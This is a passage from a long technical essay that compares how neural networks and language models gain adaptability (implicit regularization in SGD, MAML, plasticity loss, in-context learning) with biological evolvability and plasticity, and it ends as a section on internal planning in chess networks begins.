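This penalizes large gradients but does not reward agreement between them. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) derived the penalty for gradient descent on the full dataset. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extended it to SGD by averaging over every possible order of the batches.

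A network with one weight, θ, illustrates the difference. Batch A has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and batch B has the loss 1.5(θ + 1)². Training starts at θ = 2 with a learning rate of 0.1. At that point, the gradient is 1 for batch A and 9 for batch B.

- A first: θ moves to 1.9, where B's gradient is 8.7, and then to 1.03.
- B first: θ moves to 1.1, where A's gradient is 0.1, and then to 1.09.

The average is 1.06. Whether SGD seems to push θ up or down depends on what it is compared with:

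| Alternative to SGD | Where θ ends | SGD's average, by comparison | What SGD seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on the two gradients added together | 1.00 | 0.06 higher | Favour agreement between batches |
| Two steps, each on the average of both batches | 1.10 | 0.04 lower | Penalise differences between batches |
| Gradient flow, to second order | 1.20 | 0.14 lower | Penalise large gradients |

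The middle row is probably the fairest comparison, since it keeps the learning rate and number of steps the same. It matches a result from Smith and colleagues, who split SGD's penalty into two parts. One part also applies to training on the full dataset, and the other penalises batches whose gradients differ from the average. So SGD has some tendency to avoid parameter settings where the batches' gradients disagree.

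The word "agreement" is a little misleading, because a larger dot product can mean that the two batches' gradients point in more similar directions or that the network is doing worse on both batches. In the example, the dot product is 3(θ² − 1), which grows as θ rises above 2. The two gradients already point the same way, so the product grows only because both gradients get larger, and both losses rise too.

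*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) recovered Barrett and Dherin's penalty from the steps of real training runs. This required comparing each step with gradient flow, because full-dataset training matches the ordinary gradient step exactly, and a comparison with that step would have shown no penalty.

All of these formulas describe small effects. Smith and colleagues assume that the learning rate multiplied by the number of batches in the dataset is small, which they call an extreme approximation. Their result describes the average of many runs, so a single run may differ. The penalty is also zero wherever the gradients are zero. The formulas don't carry over directly to Adam, which *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) analyses separately.

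#### Agreement within a task and between tasks

Even where SGD does favour agreement, the agreement is between batches of the current training data. The gradient of a future task doesn't appear in the formula. The network with weights *u* and *v* shows how much this matters. Start with *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, where a larger *v* would make either task quicker to learn, and take two steps with a learning rate of 0.1:

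| Batches | *v* after two steps | Effect on adaptability |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the same task | 1.009 | Slightly better |
| One from each task | 0.989 | Slightly worse |
| Both tasks mixed equally in each batch | 1 | None |

When the two batches come from the same task, the step on the first also helps with the second, and *v* grows. When they come from opposite tasks, each step undoes the other, and SGD reduces the conflict by shrinking *v*, which makes the network harder to teach. Language models train on mixed batches, so the third row is closest to their case, although real batches never balance perfectly.

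The dot-product term can raise or lower adaptability, depending on how engineers arrange the data. I think that is reason enough not to treat it as selection for evolvability.

### Methods that reward adaptability openly

Engineers can put adaptability into the loss itself. The best-known method is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which looks for starting weights φ that give a low loss *after* some training on a new task. Nichol and colleagues write its goal as

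$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ L_{\tau,B}\big(U_{\tau,A}(\phi)\big) \right]$$

Here τ is a randomly chosen task, $U_{\tau,A}(\phi)$ is the weights after a few gradient steps on some examples A from that task, and $L_{\tau,B}$ is the loss on other examples B from the same task. MAML works backwards through the training steps to compute how the final loss depends on the starting weights, then adjusts those weights to reduce the loss.

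In the two-weight network, ordinary training favours no particular value of *v*, but MAML does. With *u* at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the loss after one training step is lowest when *v* is about 3.16. At that value, the step solves either task exactly.

Working backwards through many steps takes a lot of computation, so Nichol and colleagues studied two methods that need less. First-order MAML ignores the second derivatives. Reptile, which they introduced, takes several steps on one task, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result, and repeats this with another task. Both still contain the dot-product term, but only for batches from the same task. Relative to the main gradient, the term is twice as strong in MAML as in first-order MAML, and twice as strong in first-order MAML as in Reptile. With only one step per task, Reptile becomes ordinary SGD and loses this term.

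In *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, Yom (2026) doubts that gradients can reward learning over long periods. Small differences in the weights can compound over many steps, so the gradient of a distant result may become unstable. Yom proposes letting many randomly varied learners run for a long time and selecting those that improve most. The argument rests on theory and toy examples. Its conclusion that gradient descent is unfit to produce learning systems goes too far, since language models trained this way learn from examples in their input. The argument is more convincing as an explanation of why MAML works best when the new task needs only a few steps.

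Evolutionary methods avoid that difficulty because they need no gradient through the learning process. An evolution strategy can reward evolvability directly, for instance by scoring a network on how much its mutated copies differ in behaviour. It can also score networks after a period of learning, as in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, published in eLife. Each network in a population was trained briefly by gradient descent, and the best learners became parents. Their offspring inherited the weights the parents had before that training, with random changes.

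After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks were no better at a classification task before training than when they started, but they were more adaptable. They needed 148 passes through the data to learn the task, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

One of the journal's two reviewers asked for a comparison with networks that alternate brief training and random noise without selection, because it was unclear how much selection contributed. The same reviewer objected that the networks evolved for a single task, whereas real evolution prepares animals for many. The other reviewer considered the method a rediscovery, close to MAML and to earlier work that combined MAML with evolution. These are serious objections to the claim of novelty and to the biological interpretation, but MAML's existence makes it more plausible that starting weights can evolve for fast learning.

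Mutation rates can evolve too. In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025) built networks that generate random changes to their own copies and control the size of those changes. In one test, the networks had to balance a pole on a cart. At generation 600 the controls were reversed, so that "left" moved the cart right, and the population recovered nearly all its performance within a few generations.

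Selection in this experiment acted only on task score. A useful mutation rate spread along with the good networks it had produced, much as a mutator spreads in bacteria. In a simpler test with a changing landscape, the lineage of the first period's best network died out, and the second period's winner came from a parallel lineage.

### Why pretrained networks are easy to adapt

Ordinary training contains no clear reward for adaptability, but it often produces a great deal of it. Once a language model has been trained on a huge body of text (pretraining), training it on a narrower task (fine-tuning) takes far less data than learning that task from random weights.

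In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested how close pretrained models are to better solutions. They added small random changes, similar to mutations, to all of a model's weights and counted how often its score on a task improved. In models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the share of helpful changes rose steadily with size. Most of these changes improved performance on one task but harmed it on others.

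They then tried thousands of random changes, kept the best 50, and combined the resulting models' answers by vote. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat standard fine-tuning methods, though it requires running 50 models to answer each question. Part of the gain came from better-formatted answers, which was also true of some of the standard methods.

A smaller experiment suggests where this adaptability comes from. Gan and Isola trained simple networks to continue curves, then made random changes to the weights and looked for a good continuation of a straight line:

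- Without pretraining, small changes hardly affected the output, and there were no good solutions nearby.
- After pretraining on many kinds of curve, random changes produced many different continuations, some of them good.
- After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and changes produced little variety.

The second case resembles Parter and colleagues' circuits, which evolved under a range of related goals. In both, varied demands produced useful variation as a by-product.

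Fine-tuning may also need to add very little. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) froze the weights of 18 language models and learned one list of numbers for each layer, which they added to the layer's output. The addition is the same for every input, so only the frozen weights can distinguish one input from another. Across 17 tasks, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to the weight matrices, reached 74.5% with about 200 times as many trainable numbers.

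Gröger and colleagues argue that the model already has the ability before fine-tuning, which mostly switches it on. They suggest that random changes to the weights can also switch it on, which would explain Gan and Isola's results. This resembles facilitated variation, such as a growing limb's response to a change in one hormone.

But bringing out an ability a model already has is different from teaching it a new one. The constant part of LoRA's change kept 92% of the gain for rules the model could already follow, but 74% when the task was an arbitrary letter code or word table, which the model could only have learned during fine-tuning. So quick fine-tuning on familiar kinds of task is weak evidence that a model would learn something new quickly.

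### When further training reduces adaptability

Enough training can make a network harder to retrain, which suggests that ordinary training does not consistently favour adaptability. Researchers call this declining ability to learn new things *loss of plasticity*. It is unrelated to the phenotypic plasticity of organisms, and it differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before.

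Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that image networks tend to lose plasticity after long training on changing data, and that smaller networks lose it sooner, according to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings.

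The researchers trained their models on five billion tokens of English, then five billion of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how fast its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so the original was never trained on Vietnamese.

At first, most of the larger models became better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because other languages helped. Eventually every model became worse at it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. The changes were small, often around 1%. They also appeared in three small models that trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between tasks can't be the only cause.

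The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.83}$$

*P* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of five-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula places the decline at 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with one billion parameters, and at about 9 trillion tokens for one with seven billion. Some small commercial models have trained on more than that. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives roughly 260 trillion tokens, far more than the 15 trillion used to train it, but this figure is extrapolated from models over a thousand times smaller.

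Nobody knows what causes the decline. As training continued, many of the models developed larger weights and more units that were hardly ever active, but neither change tracked the decline reliably. Some remedies reset inactive units during training, which restores some of the randomness of a new network.

#### Overtrained models

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in OLMo-1B, an open model with saved copies from many stages of pretraining. The model kept improving up to three trillion tokens. But after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the three-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of that skill, and about 2% worse on science questions. The
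study found no such drop in a model with seven billion parameters, which fits the idea that larger models reach the problem later.

They traced it to growing fragility. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the noise did more damage the longer the models had been pretrained. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so the noisy model improves too. Later, fragility grows faster than the model improves, so extra pretraining makes the noisy model worse.

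The harm from overtraining seems to be mostly the loss of old skills. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill but made some of the model's old abilities deteriorate more. This supports the idea that flatness protects what a network has already learned without necessarily helping it learn faster.

The learning rate is one likely cause. A high learning rate keeps SGD out of sharp minima, but developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measured five language models' sensitivity to noise and found that it increased as the learning rate fell. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a training method that seeks flat minima delayed overtraining in small models. Higher peak learning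 rates also let models learn a new task with less forgetting, even when they raised the pretraining loss.

#### A lower loss can mean a less adaptable model

Weight decay gives the clearest evidence that the pretraining loss and adaptability can conflict. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different strengths of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning problems. The usual strength is 0.1. These were the best of the values they tried:

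| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest pretraining loss was not the best one to fine-tune. The exception was the largest model, so low loss and adaptability may conflict less at the sizes developers use. Where they do conflict, gradient descent can't favour adaptability, because it optimises only the loss.

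### Selection between training runs

An ordinary training run has no competing networks to replace one that would be slow to learn a later task. Developers, however, compare many runs and keep the designs that work. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) describes progress in machine learning as an open-ended process driven by humans.

This process meets some of the conditions for lineage selection. Han and colleagues' experiments show that models differ in how well they adapt, and nearly every new language model has to be fine-tuned, so the need to adapt recurs. A base model that responds badly to fine-tuning is likely to have fewer successors.

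Models inherit traits differently from bacteria. A new base model usually starts from random weights, so it inherits its predecessor's architecture, data and training settings, but none of what the predecessor learned. Selection between base models can therefore favour a higher weight decay or a better architecture, but it can't pass on a particular adaptable set of weights. Fine-tuned models do inherit weights from their base model, so developers who choose a base model because it fine-tunes well are selecting more literally for adaptability.

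Developers can also save copies from earlier in a training run, which matters if the best performer is no longer the best learner. Yom's proposed algorithm allows for this by judging a learner on its later performance but breeding from an earlier state. Choosing the copy of OLMo-1B saved at 2.3 trillion tokens because it does better after fine-tuning would follow the same logic.

How strongly developers select for adaptability depends on what they measure. Han and colleagues report that developers mostly choose pretraining settings by the base model's loss, and that a different team sometimes does the fine-tuning. In four of the study's five groups, developers following that rule would have picked a less adaptable model. They could select for adaptability directly by comparing trial runs after fine-tuning, but they would have to fine-tune every candidate.

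## In-context learning compared with biological plasticity

Ordinary training does not clearly reward a network for adapting well to further training, but in-context learning can lower the loss immediately, much as a plastic trait can help an animal within its lifetime.

### How a network learns with fixed weights

A transformer keeps whatever it learns from its input in the numbers it computes for each token. The best-known circuit for this kind of learning is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a document mentions the mathematician Alan Baker, and later the word "Alan" appears again. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, describe how two attention layers can predict "Baker":

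1. In the first layer, each token attends to the token before it and copies its identity. The numbers for "Baker" now also record that "Alan" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the new "Alan" attends to any position with that record, which leads it to "Baker".
3. The output layer reads the token found there and gives "Baker" a high probability.

A network could instead store in its weights that "Turing" usually follows "Alan". This would be in-weights learning (IWL), and it would lead the network to predict the wrong surname in this document.

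### One attention layer as one gradient step

Attention can also fit a rule to examples. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one simplified attention layer can produce exactly the same prediction as one step of gradient descent.

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. One way to predict the output is to fit the rule *y* = *wx* by gradient descent, starting from *w* = 0 and using half the summed squared error as the loss. The slope at the start is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10, so a step with a learning rate of 0.2 moves *w* to 2. An input of 3 then gives 6. (Von Oswald's group averages the loss over the examples, which would make the equivalent learning rate 0.4.)

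The attention layer gets the same answer without calculating *w*. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and the strength of the match determines how much of that token's value the layer passes on. Suppose the query is 3, and each pair's input is its key and its output is its value. In linear attention, the strength of the match is the query multiplied by the key. The first pair contributes (3 × 1) × 2 = 6 and the second contributes (3 × 2) × 4 = 24. If the layer multiplies the total, 30, by 0.2, it predicts 6.

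In general, with $x_q$ as the new input,

$$\eta \sum_i (x_q x_i)\, y_i = \Big(\eta \sum_i x_i y_i\Big)\, x_q$$

The left side is the attention calculation, and the right side is the prediction after one gradient step.

A learning rate of 0.2 happens to suit these two pairs. The pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6) follow the same rule, but a step at that rate would take *w* to 4 and the prediction to 12. The layer uses the same rate for every prompt, so training has to find one that works well on average.

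Training does find this solution. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on random problems of this type, its predictions matched those of a gradient step almost perfectly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no other weights would let a single linear attention layer do better on such data. Networks with several layers outperformed plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimisers, a term from the alignment literature for trained networks that run an optimisation process of their own.

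These networks were much simpler than language models. They were trained only on regression problems, and most lacked the softmax, the nonlinear function standard attention uses to turn the matches into shares that add up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only part of how in-context learning works.

### Do language models run gradient descent?

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general equivalence that also covers standard attention. A context changes what an attention layer passes to the next layer, and a suitable change in the next layer's weights would have the same effect without the context. Suppose the next layer has one weight, equal to 3, and attention passes it 2 without the context and 5 with it. The context raises the output from 6 to 15. Without the context, raising the weight to 7.5 would also give 15.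 The paper also shows that, as a prompt gets longer, the equivalent weight changes can take the form of gradient steps.

The network never computes these weight changes, though, and the proof holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to learn.

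In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, which von Oswald's group showed, from the claim that ordinary language training produces such weights. To test the second claim, they either gave the language model LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in its prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples.

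Changing the order of the examples in the prompt changed LLaMA's predictions, whereas a gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Order also affected prompting more than it affected fine-tuning with SGD or Adam. The most probable next tokens differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On a news classification task, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples. With 512, it reached 69%, comparable to prompting with only a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt may help the model recognise a task it has already learned.

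This is good evidence that prompting does not work like fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on some smaller rule represented inside the network, because the researchers could test only a few subsets of the weights. They describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

### The Bayesian account

If examples help a model recognise a task, in-context learning may be closer to Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each possible explanation as evidence arrives. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that a language model infers a hidden concept behind the prompt and uses it to predict what comes next. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the idea as a formula:

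$$Q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\tau} Q(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \tau)\; Q(\tau \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $x_t$ is the next token and τ is a possible task. The model makes a prediction for each task and weights it by the task's probability given the text.

For example, suppose a model starts with an 80% probability that a document writes dates with the month first and a 20% probability that it puts the day first, and that documents follow their own convention 95% of the time. If the text shows that 3/4 means 3 April, the probability of "day first" rises to 83%. If it then shows that 9/5 means 9 May, the probability rises to 99%. The model should now give a 94% probability that 6/7 means 6 July.

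The two accounts are compatible, since Bayes' rule specifies what a good prediction is and gradient descent is one way to get close to it. But real models follow Bayes' rule only roughly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a requirement of Bayesian prediction called the martingale property. Suppose a model is predicting coin tosses whose order doesn't matter, and it gives the next toss a 60% chance of heads. Its forecast for the toss after that, averaged over the possible results of the next one, should also be 60%. The language models they tested violated this property, and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would.

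One reason may be that the models forget. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) found that the models' updates resembled Bayesian ones but gave less weight to older evidence. With a discount factor of 0.9, an observation ten places back counts 35% as much as the latest one. Such forgetting would also make the order of examples matter, as it did for LLaMA.

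Larger models seem to update on evidence better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update more consistently. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models used evidence better and that updates occasionally matched the Bayesian answer.

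In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences from 40 artificial processes, each of which moved between hidden states. The researchers could read the correct probabilities of those states from the models' internal activity with an *R*² of 0.83 to 0.99. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. Both results can be right, because a model may represent the correct probabilities internally without giving answers that match them.

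### When plasticity pays

A network can work out answers from its context or store them in its weights, so training has to favour one method over the other. Evolution can similarly favour traits that depend on a cue from the environment or traits that develop without one. Water fleas grow protective helmets and spines only when they detect chemicals from predators, while some songbirds develop their species' song even if they grow up alone.

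*Predictability Shapes Adaptation* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) summarises the biological theory. Selection favours plasticity when the environment varies and reliable cues show which response is needed. It favours a fixed trait when the environment is very stable, the cues are unreliable or plasticity itself lowers fitness too much.

A simple calculation combines these conditions. Suppose a fixed trait that suited the last generation has a probability *s* of suiting the next. A plastic organism follows a cue that is right with probability *r* and pays a cost *c* for being able to respond. If fitness depends on how often the trait suits the environment, plasticity is better when

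$$r - c > s$$

If *r* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.05, the plastic organism scores 0.85, which beats a fixed trait when *s* is 0.5 but not when *s* is 0.95. If the cue is right only half the time, the plastic organism scores 0.45 and loses in both cases.

A plastic trait, first produced in response to a cue, can also become fixed in the genes through a process called genetic assimilation. In a 1953 experiment, Conrad Waddington used heat to make fruit flies develop wings without a cross-vein. After generations of selection for this response, the trait appeared even without the heat.

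Learning can also guide evolution towards traits that random mutation would rarely find. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published a simple model of it in 1987. In their model, a useful behaviour requires 20 switches in the brain to be set correctly, and getting 19 right brings no benefit. The switches have about a million possible combinations, so a random genotype has almost no chance of success.

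Suppose an animal inherits ten correct settings and can try out the other ten during its life. It has only 1,024 combinations to search. A relative born with 11 correct settings has 512, so on average it finds the behaviour sooner and benefits for longer. Selection can favour each additional correct setting that is inherited, even though no animal passes on what it learned.

### An experiment on stability and cues

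Ku and colleagues tested whether the same conditions determine how transformers learn. They compared in-context learning to plasticity and in-weights learning to fixed traits, and trained small four-layer transformers on two tasks:

| | Sine waves | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Ten points on a curve | Two images, each labelled 0 or 1 |
| What the network predicts | The curve's height at another point | The label of a third image, which shows one of the same characters |
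| More reliable cues | Less noise in the points | Labels in the prompt are more often correct |
| A more stable environment | The curve changes less between training steps | Each character's label is less likely to flip between steps |

In both tasks, the network could use the prompt or what it had stored from earlier steps. The researchers combined 11 levels of stability with 12 levels of cue reliability for each task, then added nine other settings. They trained three networks per setting, 819 in total, for 50,000 steps each.

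To see which strategy a network preferred, they gave it a prompt from a new curve or a new set of labels, so that the prompt and the training environment implied different answers. They then compared its errors against both:

$$S = \frac{E_{\text{IWL}}}{E_{\text{ICL}} + E_{\text{IWL}}}$$

$E_{\text{ICL}}$ is the network's error if the prompt is right, and $E_{\text{IWL}}$ is its error if the current training environment is right. If these are 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.9. A higher score means more in-context learning, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse.

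With sine waves, the score fell as stability increased, dropping sharply near maximum stability. Reliable cues raised the score, particularly when stability was low or moderate. With characters, cue reliability mattered most until stability reached about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most networks switched to in-weights learning when stability was nearly perfect.

The switch may come so late because, at a stability of 0.95, labels still change fairly often between one prediction and the next. Each label has a 2.5% chance of flipping at every step. A step contains 128 test images from 1,623 characters, so if all characters are equally likely, the network has to predict a given character's label only about once in 13 steps. By then, the probability that the label is the same as last time is about 76%. This probability rises to about 94% at a stability of 0.99 and 99% at 0.999, which makes storing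 labels much more worthwhile.

In one exception, networks could still rely heavily on in-context learning even if the labels never changed, provided the labels in the prompt were always correct. Biologists would normally expect plasticity to decline in such an environment because maintaining it reduces fitness. In-context and in-weights learning both gave the right answer, so the task did not require the network to switch.

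#### Which strategy comes first

In the character task with perfect stability, networks typically used the prompt early in training and later relied on stored labels, a shift that Ku and colleagues compare to genetic assimilation. With sine waves at a stability of 0.8, in-context learning started lower and increased later.

They propose that the network first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn. Memorising labels for 1,623 characters is slow, while a single curve may be easier to store than a general method for fitting curves. To test this, they reduced the number of characters to as few as 100, with stability at 0.999 and cue reliability at 0.95. Networks trained on 100 characters reversed the order, starting with stored labels and gradually moving towards in-context learning.

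This supports the explanation for the starting strategy, since the experiment directly changed how hard memorising was. The later move towards in-context learning is harder to explain. The prompt was wrong 5% of the time, whereas a stored label had only a 0.05% chance of going out of date at each step. The learning rate also fell during each run, so the weights may have come to change too slowly to keep up with flipped labels.

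### What kinds of data favour in-context learning

Burstiness is one of several features of natural text that make context useful. It is the tendency of a word to appear several times in one document and not at all in most others. According to *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Chan and colleagues showed in 2022 that bursty training data encourage in-context learning and suppress in-weights learning. Chen's group used a version of the task in which a bursty prompt contains eight labelled images, three of them from the same class as the image the network has to label.

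Chan and colleagues also found that both kinds of learning could coexist when class frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution in which the second most common class appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Presumably the common classes appear often enough to memorise, while the many rare ones keep the context useful.

Musat and colleagues derived how such features affect the gradient in a simplified two-layer transformer. In-weights learning comes first there because it takes only one change, while an induction head needs three parts to work together. Once the network has memorised the common pairs, its loss on them is near zero, so they no longer provide a gradient for building the induction head. The share of the gradient that remains is

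$$f_r + (1 - f_r) f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens and $f_v$ is how often a common token has an unusual partner, such as "Baker" after "Alan". If these are 10% and 20%, the induction head gets 28% of the gradient it would otherwise receive. Burstiness works the other way. If the relevant pair appears three times in a long context instead of once, the gradient is about three times as large.

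Cue reliability also matters in full-sized language models. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on translation and other tasks, with worked examples in each prompt. When they chose the examples at random, most had little to do with the sentence to translate, and the models gradually lost the ability to use even a closely related example. When they always chose similar examples, the models learned less of the task in their weights and became somewhat more likely to copy irrelevant answers. A mixture of related and unrelated examples preserved both in-context learning and learning in the weights.

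The trade-off also depends on the network's design. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a 12-layer transformer was better than a 4-layer one at learning from context but worse at learning in its weights. Giving the transformer a more expressive image encoder almost eliminated in-context learning. A redesigned network that processed the context and the new image separately did well at both kinds of learning, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

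### Task diversity and the loss of in-context learning

A network can memorise a few tasks more easily than thousands. Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained on too few regression tasks only memorised them, and that a general ability to learn new ones appeared above a threshold of task diversity. Singh and colleagues reported the same year that in-context learning can appear during training and later give way to in-weights learning.

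*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) explains both results with a model simple enough to solve. Each document has one of *D* topics, and a topic is a list of how often each of *K* words appears. The network can predict the next word in two ways.

The in-context method counts the words so far and estimates each word's probability as

$$\frac{\text{times the word has appeared} + 1}{\text{words so far} + K}$$

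With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that has appeared three times in the first ten gets a probability of 4/42, or about 10%. This method works for any topic, including new ones. The specialised method stores the word frequencies of all *D* topics, identifies the document's topic, and predicts from that topic's frequencies. It is more accurate on familiar topics because recognising a known topic takes fewer words than estimating the word frequencies of a new one.

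The specialised method has to learn about *DK* frequencies, so it needs many more training words than that. With 64 words, there are 2,048 frequencies for 32 topics and 524,288 for 8,192 topics. The in-context method uses the same rule for every topic, so the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on *D*. Trained transformers behaved as the theory predicts. Those trained on 32 topics matched the specialised method and did worse than uniform guessing on new topics, while those trained on 8,192 matched the in-context method on both old and new topics.

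More documents eventually favour specialisation, whatever the number of topics. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that in-context learning is inevitably lost as the training data grow, unless a limit on the network's size or training stops it from specialising. Real text keeps introducing new names and facts, so language models may never lose in-context learning for much of the text they process.

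*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) gives an exact solution for the training of a single linear attention layer on any finite number of regression tasks. If the layer has twice as many weights as there are training tasks, moving the weights along at least half of the possible directions doesn't change its error on those tasks. The loss is flat in those directions only because there are too few training tasks, so this is another case where flatness doesn't show that a network is adaptable.

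### Where the parallel with plasticity holds

As the biological theory predicts, varied tasks and informative prompts favour in-context learning, while stable tasks favour storing the answer. Ku and colleagues claim only this parallel, not that the mechanisms are equivalent.

Assimilation shows how the mechanisms differ. Waddington's flies came to develop veinless wings without the heat because selection had changed which gene variants they carried, whereas a network that memorises a character's label changes its weights directly in response to the error. In Cagnetta and Christensen's model, the specialised network still uses cues, because it reads the document to identify the topic. It resembles a water flea choosing between two inherited forms, but it has lost the ability to handle a topic outside its stored list.

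The Baldwin effect may not carry over either. Learning helps in Hinton and Nowlan's model because mutation is blind and near misses otherwise bring no benefit, whereas gradient descent can use partial improvements directly. If the network already gets the answer from the prompt, little error remains to drive memorisation. Ku and colleagues suggest that in-context learning could still speed up in-weights learning if the second reuses circuits built for the first. Singh and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this idea, having found that the two strategies cooperate as well as compete.

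In-context learning most closely resembles biological plasticity in the timing of its benefit. A water flea's helmet protects the flea that grows it, so selection can favour plasticity even before any descendants benefit. In-context learning also lowers the loss immediately. With 32 words in Cagnetta and Christensen's model, uniform guessing gives a loss of 3.47, while knowing a document's word frequencies would reduce it to about 3.06 on average. A network that estimates those frequencies from the text gets part of that reduction on the current batch.

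MAML has to build learning into its loss explicitly, but next-token prediction does this automatically because its loss measures the network's predictions after the network has processed the context. Training on varied sequences can therefore produce in-context learning without any selection for future adaptability.

Success on new tasks is then a by-product, and it has limits. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on several families of regression tasks. Training on related families together made in-context learning appear sooner. The networks could handle new combinations of the directions in which the training tasks varied, but they failed on tasks that required a direction missing from training. Parter and colleagues found a similar limit in simulated RNA molecules.

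## Internal search in trained networks

Internal search, like in-context learning, can lower a network's loss immediately. A chess network that compares several continuations before it moves should choose better moves in the current batch, so training could favour this comparison even though the loss does not depend on future tasks.

### How to recognise internal search

Evidence that a network searches internally has to come from its activations, which are the numbers its units pass on. Good moves alone aren't enough, because they could also come from stored rules of thumb, in-context learning or reasoning written out as text.

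Look-ahead is a weaker ability than search. A network looks ahead if it represents even one future line of play and uses it to choose a move, but it searches only if it also compares that line with others.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Researchers often look for such plans with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one kind of information from a network's activations.

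A successful probe isn't enough to show that a network plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later numbers, but counting in twos takes no planning. Researchers therefore also have to alter the supposed plan and check that the network's choice changes to match.

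### Look-ahead in a chess network

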